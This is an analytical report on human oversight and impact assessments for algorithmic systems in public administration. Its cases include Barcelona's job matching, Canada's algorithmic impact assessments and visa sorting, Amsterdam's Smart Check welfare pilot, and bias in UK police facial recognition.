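The most useful record is a random sample of cases with the correct answer for each, including cases where the reviewer agreed with the system. Checking only the overrides would miss every error that reviewers let through. Suppose an independent panel decides 1,000 benefit claims afresh and finds that the system was wrong on 50. The agency can then count how many of those 50 the reviewers corrected and how many of the other 950 they wrongly changed.

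Where no correct answer exists, as with many risk scores, the time spent on each case helps show whether reviewers examined it. If they confirm most outputs within 20 seconds of opening a thick file, they can't have read it. Longer times are harder to interpret, since a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. Catalonia's validators do not appear especially rushed. RisCanvi affected about 7,713 people as of 2022, according to Euronews (2024). If each person has two assessments a year, each of the roughly 100 validators handles about three a week, on top of their other work.

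A low override rate may also reflect the work it takes to disagree. In Catalonia, for example, a second person must validate changes. An agency could measure this effect by taking a random half of cases and asking reviewers to give a reason in those cases whether they agree or disagree. If overrides became much more common in that half, reviewers had been overriding less often because disagreeing took more work.

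Finally, the agency needs to know which cases its staff override. If staff mostly override cases where the file contains information the system wasn't given, that suggests they are reading the files. Large differences in override rates between reviewers with similar caseloads suggest that some are making many mistakes. The pattern can also point to discrimination. For Black prisoners in Canada, staff chose a lower security level than the scale indicated in 16% of cases and a higher one in 9%. Judging whether this is fair requires the equivalent figures for other prisoners and data on how prisoners behaved afterwards.

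### Barcelona's job-matching service

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited how Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers. The audit covered all seven stages of the process, using about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022. When an employer sends in a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns the requirements into search terms and filters. The analyst then searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and picks a shortlist from the profiles it returns. The employer interviews and hires.

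The overall result looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal for some types of jobs and candidates.

| Jobs or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% |
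| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% |

For mid-salary jobs, full-time jobs and candidates aged 46 to 55, women's chance of reaching a shortlist was less than 80% of men's. US guidelines treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of adverse impact, though Spanish and EU law set no such threshold. The data did not include qualifications, skills or work experience, so differences in these could explain part of the gap.

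The analysts' performance as human reviewers is hard to judge, mainly because they kept almost no record of their work. They did not record their search terms or their reasons for choosing one candidate over another. TalentClue lets users filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether the analysts used those filters. The agency doesn't know which profiles each search left out, and the vendor did not reveal how the platform ranks the rest. The dataset also contained no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Galdón-Clavell could not establish whether the service had excluded them or someone had removed them from the data.

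At Barcelona Activa, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies in real estate and architecture but 14.6% of those shortlisted. If the analysts preferred men, the agency would need to retrain them. If they worked down a list on which the platform had ranked men higher, it would need to challenge its vendor. If employers asked for experience that fewer of the women had, it would need to question the job requirements. Without records, the agency can't tell which of these happened. A person chose every shortlist, but an auditor can't find out whether those people corrected the platform's bias or added their own.

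The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the share of candidates shortlisted fell from about 18% to 9%. Better decisions by analysts or tougher competition for each vacancy might explain the narrowing, and again the records can't show how much each contributed.

Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, which audits systems for paying clients, and used its audit method. The paper recommends continuous monitoring with help from independent evaluators, a service that organisations like Eticas could sell. This is a reason for some caution about the recommendation and the choice of disparities to highlight. The finding that search terms and reasons were absent is simpler and does not depend on the audit method.

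### Rating oversight from documents

In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) tried to judge from public documents whether human oversight was real in six state and county systems. The systems deal with unemployment fraud in New York and Michigan, Medicaid health plans in Illinois, homelessness prevention in Los Angeles County, child protection in Allegheny County, and support for young people leaving foster care in Washington State. Dedyaev scored oversight 0 if it was absent or nominal, 1 if a person checked the output after the system had decided, and 2 if a person made the decision with the system's support. To decide whether oversight was nominal, Dedyaev looked for evidence of how often reviewers rejected the system's recommendations.

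As noted above, careful reviewers of a very accurate system could get the same result on this test as people who never open the file. The scale also combines when a person gets involved with whether that person makes any difference. Among the systems in which a person sees a score before deciding, only Allegheny County's had published override data to support its rating. One researcher picked the six cases to test a theory about how welfare systems become more punitive, and then did all the coding.

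Dedyaev concludes that Green's criticism of human oversight holds when people check a decision the system has already made, but not when they use its output to make their own. Allegheny's record gives this some support, but it is an awkward example because workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject the highest scores, which made their task much closer to checking a decision already made.

The study's point about who is harmed by mistakes is more persuasive. Los Angeles County uses its predictions to offer people help before they become homeless. If the county selects someone who would have managed alone, it loses some money, but nobody loses a benefit. A reviewer who misses that error does much less damage than one who misses a false accusation of fraud. But people who are wrongly passed over still go without help, and they may never know they were considered. The reasoning behind VioGén's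 one-way rule is similar, since an officer's mistaken override takes up police time but can't reduce a woman's protection.

### Staffing the review

Heavy workloads can weaken review even when the rules stay the same. Eticas cites 2020 research that found Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's ratings as the pandemic added to their work. It had no data on whether women received worse protection as a result.

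Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said at a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas argued that the department should let AI tools do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a strong framework for managing risk. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection spoke in favour of human involvement at the same event.

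Rojas was talking about AI agents on government networks, not about decisions on food assistance or other benefits, and gave no staffing figures. The remarks are not evidence that the department has stopped reviewing decisions about people. But staff cuts would create the same difficulty in a benefits office. If an agency lost a third of its reviewers and still sent them every file, a fifteen-minute review would have to shrink to ten minutes, and the agency could still report that a person reviews every case.

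The agency could also review fewer cases more thoroughly. In the earlier example, reviewing 10,000 claims took 2,500 hours, and after the cut the agency would have about 1,670. If the system recommends refusing 3,000 claims, the remaining staff could spend 33 minutes on each. Some wrongful payments would go unchecked, but people at risk of losing their income would get more than twice as much review time as before.

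## What published impact assessments contain

Officials complete impact assessments before a system goes into use, when no override records exist yet. Canada has required and published these assessments for longer than any other country. Readers can judge from them whether officials answered the questions fully and candidly, but not whether the assessment reduced harm. Even a thorough assessment may change nothing, and a system may be harmless even if its assessment was careless.

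### How answers become an impact level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat currently divides the points in its questionnaire as follows.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: project | 10 | 22 |
| Risk: system | 9 | 17 |
| Risk: algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Risk: type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Risk: impact | 20 | 52 |
| Risk: data | 16 | 55 |
| Mitigation: consultation | 4 | 10 |
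| Mitigation: other measures | 37 | 67 |

Under these weights, severe effects on people can't put a system at Level III by themselves. A system with all 52 impact points and all 8 points for the type of decision, but none elsewhere, would score 36%, which is Level II. Any real system would also score some points on the questions about data, technology and the project, but a system with these scores would need about 26 points there before the directive required a human to make the final decision.

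The 15% deduction for good mitigation answers is all or nothing, so a department with 61 of the 77 mitigation points gets none of it. The deduction moves systems with a raw score between 51% and about 59% from Level III to Level II. With the deduction, a system stays at Level IV only if its raw score is about 89% or more. Because 67 of the mitigation points come from measures other than consultation, a department could earn the deduction without scoring any for consultation.

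### Who checks the answers

Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, published by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, reports that the secretariat oversees compliance and helps departments with the form, but that departments do not have to work with its team. Benoit Deshaies, a director at the secretariat, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. IT departments often ran the early ones, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped to do them.

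Level I systems also don't need the peer review required at higher levels. A machine-learning model that helps manage the employment insurance workload scored 30 risk points on an older version of the form, which placed it at Level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. It therefore needed no peer review and no notice to claimants. The low score may well be right, but no independent expert had to check the answers that produced it.

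*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a draft that secretariat staff members Bitar, Hall and Deshaies wrote for consultations in 2022, describes further gaps in the directive. According to the draft, the directive did not specify when departments had to publish an assessment, and some had published theirs only after the system was in use. It also did not specify when peer reviews should take place, and it did not require departments to publish them. It required a "meaningful explanation" of decisions without defining one, so departments could differ widely in how much they told clients. Bitar and colleagues proposed that an explanation cover the system's role in the decision, the data, the criteria it applied and its output.

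The possible penalties for breaking the directive ranged from extra training to fines for individuals. At the time of the draft, the secretariat had not disciplined anyone.

The Government of Canada amended the directive in April 2023. Departments now had to publish both the assessment and the peer review findings before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The government says the changes also included new measures on explanation and bias testing, and questions about the reasons for automation. In June 2025 it added more detailed questions about systems and their impacts, and more space for written answers.

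The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to check the questionnaire first. If the answers don't match the evidence, the reviewer should stop until the department resolves the discrepancy. The final report should confirm the impact level and separate major problems, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems.

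This is an improvement, because an understated answer can remove other protections. But the department still chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work. Reviewers get access to the model "where possible" and do not have to reproduce its results. The guide encourages departments to publish their response to the review but does not require it, so readers may see what an expert recommended but not whether the department acted on it.

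### A visa system, from answers to safeguards

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. It also finds some applicants eligible without an officer's assessment. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examined the impact assessment IRCC published for this system and the accompanying peer review.

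IRCC answered that the system uses personal information from several sources and that its workings are not difficult to explain. It rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", because the software sorts applications, makes only positive decisions and follows immigration law. The overall score put the system at Level II, which, according to Das and colleagues, required peer review, basic bias testing, quarterly reviews, and ways for staff to override the system and for applicants to challenge decisions.

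IRCC kept more human involvement than Level II requires. Officers make the final decision on every application, including every refusal. When the software finds an applicant eligible, an officer still checks whether the person is admissible to Canada, and can reconsider their eligibility.

The officers do not see the software's rules or analysis, which should keep them from anchoring on its answer but also prevents them from correcting its sorting. If the software wrongly classifies a simple application as complex, the applicant gets an officer's full attention but loses the faster route, and the officer has no reason to suspect a mistake.

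The National Research Council, a federal research body, carried out the peer review. Its report identifies the model as a decision tree, which sorts applications through a series of simple tests. The reviewers called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" and supported retraining the model every three months. They also recommended experimenting with more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain. The review dealt mainly with the modelling and contained little about how officers decide.

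An outsider cannot tell from the praise or the safeguards whether the system treats people fairly. The assessment gives little detail on which facts about an applicant the model uses, how it defines complexity or how the sorting affects the result. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer. IRCC reports testing for bias, keeping audit trails and logging overrides, but notes repeatedly that many supporting documents are not public. Its account of bias testing refers to gender but contains little about nationality or wealth, which seem at least as likely to matter in a visa decision.

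### What applicants wanted to know

Das and colleagues compared these documents with what applicants wrote online. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts, dating back to June 2021, from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters. The researchers closely read the three clusters specifically about visitor visas, which held about 5% of the posts. These covered refusals, waiting times and when or how to apply.

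In these posts, applicants tried to work out the rules from each other's results. One asked why a friend had been refused a visa for a four-hour layover after reporting C$1,500 for the stay. Others asked whether having a US visa would speed up processing, or compared their wait with the official estimate. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused wondered whether they should apply again before the birth or wait, in case another refusal hurt their chances later.

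The researchers describe three gaps between the official account and applicants' experiences. The reviewers found the system transparent, but applicants could not see how their cases would be judged. IRCC presents one procedure for everyone, while applicants suspect that nationality and place of application affect their treatment. IRCC describes the effects as moderate and reversible, but receiving a visa later does not make up for missing a birth or a wedding.

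The posts can't show that the software caused any of these problems. People who have been refused or kept waiting are probably more likely to post, and officers, not the software, refuse applications. The researchers did not compare waiting times before and after IRCC introduced the system. They argue that the system mostly benefits applicants with simple cases, which is plausible, but handling those cases faster could also free officers to deal with the rest.

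The study is better evidence that applicants cannot find answers to their questions in the assessment. Some of those questions are outside its scope. For example, the traveller could not learn from a full description of the decision tree how much money is enough for a layover, because an officer made that judgement. That explanation would have to be in the refusal letter. But delay results from how the system sorts people, so an assessment could reasonably include an estimate of who waits longer.

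### A lawyer's use of the documents

The assessments have been more useful to people who represent applicants. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye that IRCC's automated systems were profoundly changing the work of lawyers who defend immigrants and refugees. The published assessments are the main public source of information on how those systems work.

Tao had criticised the assessment process and had asked for the gender and diversity analyses behind IRCC's assessments, with little success. IRCC then published one of these analyses with its assessment of a tool for sorting work permit applications under an international youth programme. The analysis helped Tao and other lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants.

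A lawyer who knows this can check whether the tool has misread a client's travel history, or ask whether a refusal is really based on nationality. This is a clear benefit of publication, which Selbst expected, but Kaye does not report a case in which the information changed a decision. The information also came from a supporting document, and IRCC often withheld such documents for the visitor visa system. The benefit goes mainly to applicants who can pay for a lawyer or find one who works for free.

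### How many systems have an assessment

The number of published assessments has grown slowly. Bitar and colleagues counted five in the 2022 draft. CTV News reported 18 in April 2024 (*Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*), and Kaye counted 22 that August, nearly half of them from IRCC. Departments have since published more on the Open Government Portal, including one, dated November 2024, for a border reporting app.

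Counts of government AI are much higher. The Logic reported that researcher Joanna Redden's database listed 303 uses by federal agencies and other bodies. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a list of more than 400 systems in 42 institutions.

Dividing 22 by 400 gives about 5%, which can't be read as a compliance rate because the register includes systems that departments are still exploring. The directive covers only systems used in administrative decisions, and it excludes those developed or bought before April 2020. Bitar and colleagues thought that the pandemic and unawareness of the rules had also kept the early numbers down.

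In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. This figure does not show how many systems need an assessment, because a tool that only officials use can still affect the public, as the visa software does. The researchers also found that the register contains little information about the discretion and training of the people who operate the systems.

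Before the register appeared, the law professor Teresa Scassa recommended that it link each system to its assessment. Assessments are meant to be on the government's portal "and some are", she wrote in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. If the register also stated whether the directive applies to each system, anyone could count the missing assessments. The government consulted the public on a new version between January and March 2026, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

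It is equally hard to tell how often departments update their assessments. The directive requires departments to review them on a schedule each department sets for itself, and whenever a system's functions or scope change. The Open Government Portal shows when each record was published and last modified.

| Assessment | Released | Last modified |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa sorting | January 2022 | January 2025 |
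| Visitor records | October 2022 | February 2025 |
| Private refugee sponsorship | December 2022 | November 2024 |
| Post-graduate work permits | September 2023 | November 2024 |
| Youth programme work permits | November 2023 | November 2024 |
| Hiring pilot at the Treasury Board secretariat | February 2024 | November 2024 |
| Border reporting app | November 2024 | February 2026 |

These dates probably overstate how often departments reconsider the risks. On the Open Government Portal, both work permit records and the refugee sponsorship record changed on 22 November 2024, and the hiring pilot's record changed the day before. Routine website edits would explain this better than four separate reassessments. The listings also omit the date each system went into use, so they can't show whether departments now publish assessments before launch.

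### When only good results appear

Missing assessments matter more if the systems without them are the worse ones. New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows how this can happen. It requires private employers to have their tools audited for bias, post the results, and tell candidates when they use such a tool. Employers that do not comply can be fined.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audits from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked, or about 5%. Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 80%, the rule-of-thumb threshold for adverse impact that also appeared in the Barcelona audit.

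Hiring tools in the city may be less fair than the published audits suggest. Suppose 100 employers use such tools and half would fail an audit. If only five employers publish their results, and all five passed, every public audit shows a pass. Employers can withhold a failed audit without openly breaking the law, because they have considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tool. For the same reason, Wright and colleagues could not say how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law. An employer that posts nothing may have hidden a bad result, decided that the law does not apply, or never used such a tool.

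Canadian departments have similar discretion, because they make the initial decision about whether a system falls under the directive. The published assessments could be unrepresentative in either direction. Departments that take risks seriously may be more likely to publish, which would make the public assessments better than average. Departments with controversial systems may also face more pressure to publish, and IRCC's large share of the total fits that explanation. A Canadian assessment has no pass mark, so a department has less reason to hide a high score than an employer has to hide a failed audit.

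Canadian departments have to publish only the second of their two assessments. If officials find a serious problem early and fix it, the published answers describe the repaired system and may not show that there was a problem. Publishing both versions would let readers see which answers changed.

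## Whether assessments have changed or stopped government projects

Canada's published assessments rarely show what officials changed because of them, so the evidence comes from a few projects with fuller records. For each project, we have to ask what would probably have happened without the assessment. A project may end after a critical report because the money ran out, and a system may stay in use after one because officials fixed it.

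### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Caseworkers already did this by hand and flagged around 7% of applicants. Investigators could then demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. They found no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city wanted to flag fewer people and find more real errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

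The model scored each applicant on 15 facts, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose scores staff can break down factor by factor. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems with the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", far above the rate among ordinary applicants, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

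The city completed a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment, all listed in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for the system. It also planned three stages of human review. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would make the decision. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

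The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its objections persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It said the experiment should end, but the city continued it.

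### A bias test and a correction

City staff then ran the model on the previous year's applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Several ways of comparing the errors gave conflicting results for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
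| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure, which compares the burden of needless investigations on each group. By that measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

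To correct this, the developers gave more weight in training to past cases of non-Western applicants who had not needed investigation and Western applicants who had, and less weight to the opposite cases. This weakened the link in the training data between characteristics common among migrants and a need for investigation. After retraining, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. However, the likelihood that a flag was correct now differed more between groups, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

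The city had also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's pattern before it was corrected. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers, and the city decided to try it on real applications.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants.

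Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a cutoff that was too low, which the city could have raised. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. A gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women equally.

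The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, the model could be compared only with the caseworkers' earlier results.

The project team wanted about another year to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later told the city council that such a biased result would have been very hard to justify. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

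### What stopped Smart Check

The written assessments do not seem to have stopped the project. All the bodies that approved it did so before the pilot, and the human rights assessment did not prevent the launch. The Algorithm Register entry, last edited in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate.

The early bias test changed the model, but the change failed on new applicants. The Participation Council made its main objection 20 months before the project ended, so its opposition was not enough to stop the project on its own either. The pilot supplied the new evidence and contributed most to the decision to stop. But the team that ran the pilot would have continued the project, so someone outside the team had to act on the results. Groot Wassink expected criticism from other parties, and the Participation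 Council's opposition and earlier Dutch welfare scandals probably made that threat more serious.

Ending the pilot probably spared some people an unnecessary investigation, since the model was flagging more applicants without finding a larger share of real problems. But it did not address the caseworkers' own bias. The city went back to the old process and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it.

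### UK police searches after a critical test

Police in the UK can compare a face from a crime scene with about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns the most similar faces above a chosen similarity score, or threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software using 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The first column below shows how often the software found a person who was in the database. The others show how often it returned at least one face when the person was not in the database.

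| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, received the first findings in March 2024, according to a parliamentary answer by the policing minister, Jones (2026), in *Police*. Police chiefs learned of the findings that September, according to internal documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. According to the same documents, the chiefs' national council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained about losing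 leads. Under the stricter setting, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

About 420 of every 1,000 searches stopped producing a candidate, a much larger drop than the laboratory results would suggest. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost fewer than two correct matches in every hundred. But the volunteers' photographs were generally clear, while police often search with blurred camera footage, which can lower the scores of correct matches too. Nobody outside the police can tell how many of the lost candidates were the right person. Police could have estimated this by following up a sample of old leads before reversing the decision.

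Neither the Home Office nor the police council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports a correct-match rate of over 99% at the operational setting. In the laboratory test, that rate required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. False matches may also be more common in practice than in the test, because each police search covers about a hundred times as many photographs.

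The Home Office justified continued use by pointing to human review, in which a trained operator and then an investigator must examine each possible match and look for other evidence. Police chiefs also reissued guidance and updated their equality assessments. Confidence in human review helped keep the system in use, although the laboratory had not tested whether operators remove the system's measured bias. The Australian passport officers who did a similar task were right on fewer than half of their lists.

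The police inspectorate examined retrospective facial recognition searches in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and some acted without enough other evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, although the Home Office had bought a replacement that it said could run without significant differences between groups.

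Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned a possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the software vendor CaraComp that cites the inspectorate. The two counts may cover different searches, but 74% is hard to reconcile with a return to the setting that produced 14%.

The harm to individuals is mostly unknown. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes how police arrested a Southampton man over a burglary 100 miles away, but the search that misidentified him may have used a different database. His photograph was on file only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

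### The Bridges ruling on live facial recognition

In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force's use of facial recognition was unlawful. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had objected to cameras in Cardiff that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The court gave three reasons. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The data protection assessment was deficient because it wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe the right to privacy. The force had also breached its equality duty by failing to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

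The deficient assessment was probably not decisive, since the court's criticism of it followed from its ruling on discretion. The equality duty mattered more for later practice. The court held that the force had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, even though the manufacturer kept its training data secret. It did not find that the software was biased. The force argued that officers checked every match before acting, but the judges did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

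South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test their live software. The laboratory found no significant difference between groups when the threshold was high enough. It then reused the photographs from that test to test the national database software, so the ruling probably helped uncover the later problem, although it could not make police keep the stricter threshold.

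The ruling did not end live facial recognition either. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, Parliament's science research office. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that one force, Essex Police, had paused its cameras after academics found in a test that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other groups. The pause became public through the data protection regulator, which had audited the force.

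For the national database, outside oversight came late. The regulator learned of the bias only in the week before publication, about 20 months after the Home Office did, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The government announced a new independent watchdog in November 2026 in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked for more detail on the watchdog's powers and whether it would have enough money and expertise.

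### Two US agencies under the same privacy law

Since 2002, US agencies have had to complete a privacy impact assessment before developing or buying technology that handles personal information. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008) compares how the State Department applied this requirement to radio chips in passports with how the Department of Homeland Security applied it to radio tags in visitors' border forms.

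The State Department wrote a cursory assessment and at first planned a chip that strangers might have read from a distance. It added shielding and an electronic lock only after a public consultation drew more than 2,300 comments, nearly all of them critical. Homeland Security, which published a far more detailed assessment, used tags carrying only a number that was meaningless without access to a secure database.

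Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to who handled privacy at each agency. Homeland Security had a chief privacy officer, a post created by Congress, with experienced staff and a privacy specialist inside the border programme. At the State Department, privacy was one of many duties of a senior administrator. The two cases show that a legal duty to complete an assessment can produce very different work, but they can't prove that the privacy officer made the difference, because the programmes also faced different technical and diplomatic constraints. Homeland Security later abandoned the border tags, largely because they performed badly in field tests, so here too a trial ended a project that had passed its assessment.

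### Fifty years of environmental assessments

Environmental assessments have the longest record. *The Interminable Issue of Effectiveness* (Cashmore and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the research and concluded that the assessments usually led to modest changes. Developers might move a road or limit working hours, but authorities seldom refused a project because of its assessment.

Such reviews may miss earlier effects. *EIA as Regulation* (Christensen et al., 2005) found that Danish developers often changed their plans in talks with officials before the formal environmental assessment. This supports the idea that assessments can deter bad proposals, but developers might have made some of those changes anyway.

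Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) explains how environmental impact assessments gained influence in two US agencies, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. The agencies hired environmental specialists to write the assessments. The specialists could tell engineers that a weak analysis would lose in court, and they needed that threat to get their colleagues' attention. Outside groups made the threat credible by suing, and they needed the specialists' published analysis to build their cases.

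US courts enforce this procedure but do not require agencies to choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that an agency may proceed with a damaging project once it has properly considered the damage. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to defer more to agencies on what an assessment must cover, which weakens the threat Taylor described.

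### Why algorithms need a different kind of assessment

In these cases, assessments had more influence when they came early, when specialists had enough standing to challenge their colleagues, and when someone outside could penalize officials for ignoring a problem. Amsterdam had specialists and started early, but its first correction failed. The UK police had an expert finding, but no outside body was ready to enforce it. Early timing may matter less for software than for a dam, because a dam is hard to remove once built, while a city can switch off a model after three months. A poor forecast about a model therefore does less lasting damage if officials measure the results and are willing to stop.

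Software's effects can also change when its code doesn't. The errors of Amsterdam's Smart Check shifted from one group to another when the city used it on new applicants, so agencies need to repeat their tests after launch. Inspectors can measure river pollution with an agreed method, but Amsterdam had to choose between measures of fairness that gave opposite answers, and specialists can explain that choice but can't settle it by measurement.

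Algorithmic impact assessments are also harder for outsiders to enforce than environmental ones. People who live near a planned dam usually know about it and can organise and sue before construction starts. Ed Bridges could challenge the Cardiff cameras because he knew police were using them in public. But someone whose custody photograph appears in a list of possible suspects usually won't find out unless an officer comes to the door.

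## The United States' minimum practices, from rule to compliance record

US use case inventories identify which AI uses are high-impact, so outsiders can follow the safeguards tool by tool. By 3 April 2026, agencies had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not meet the minimum practices. The resulting record is process evidence, showing what agencies reported about their safeguards and which tools they kept, relabelled or retired.

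### Two deadlines, sixteen months apart

Under the 2024 memorandum, agencies that could not comply by 1 December 2024 could ask OMB for a non-renewable extension of up to a year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border control, immigration enforcement and airport security, asked for only five, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. Two covered Babel and Fivecast ONYX, commercial tools that search and analyse social media. The department did not explain why it needed the extensions, and it published nothing about the two tools' risks in the meantime.

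The entries for systems that met the deadline could be just as uninformative. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS border agency, gave the same answer for every rights- or safety-impacting use without an extension, saying that it had tested the system and dealt with the risks but that the details might be too sensitive to publish. These uses made up a third of all deployed DHS uses in those categories.

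The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 and gave agencies another year to comply. An agency with an extension to 30 November 2025 for a tool therefore seems to have gained four more months, and a tool that did not comply in December 2024 could have run for sixteen months before the new deadline.

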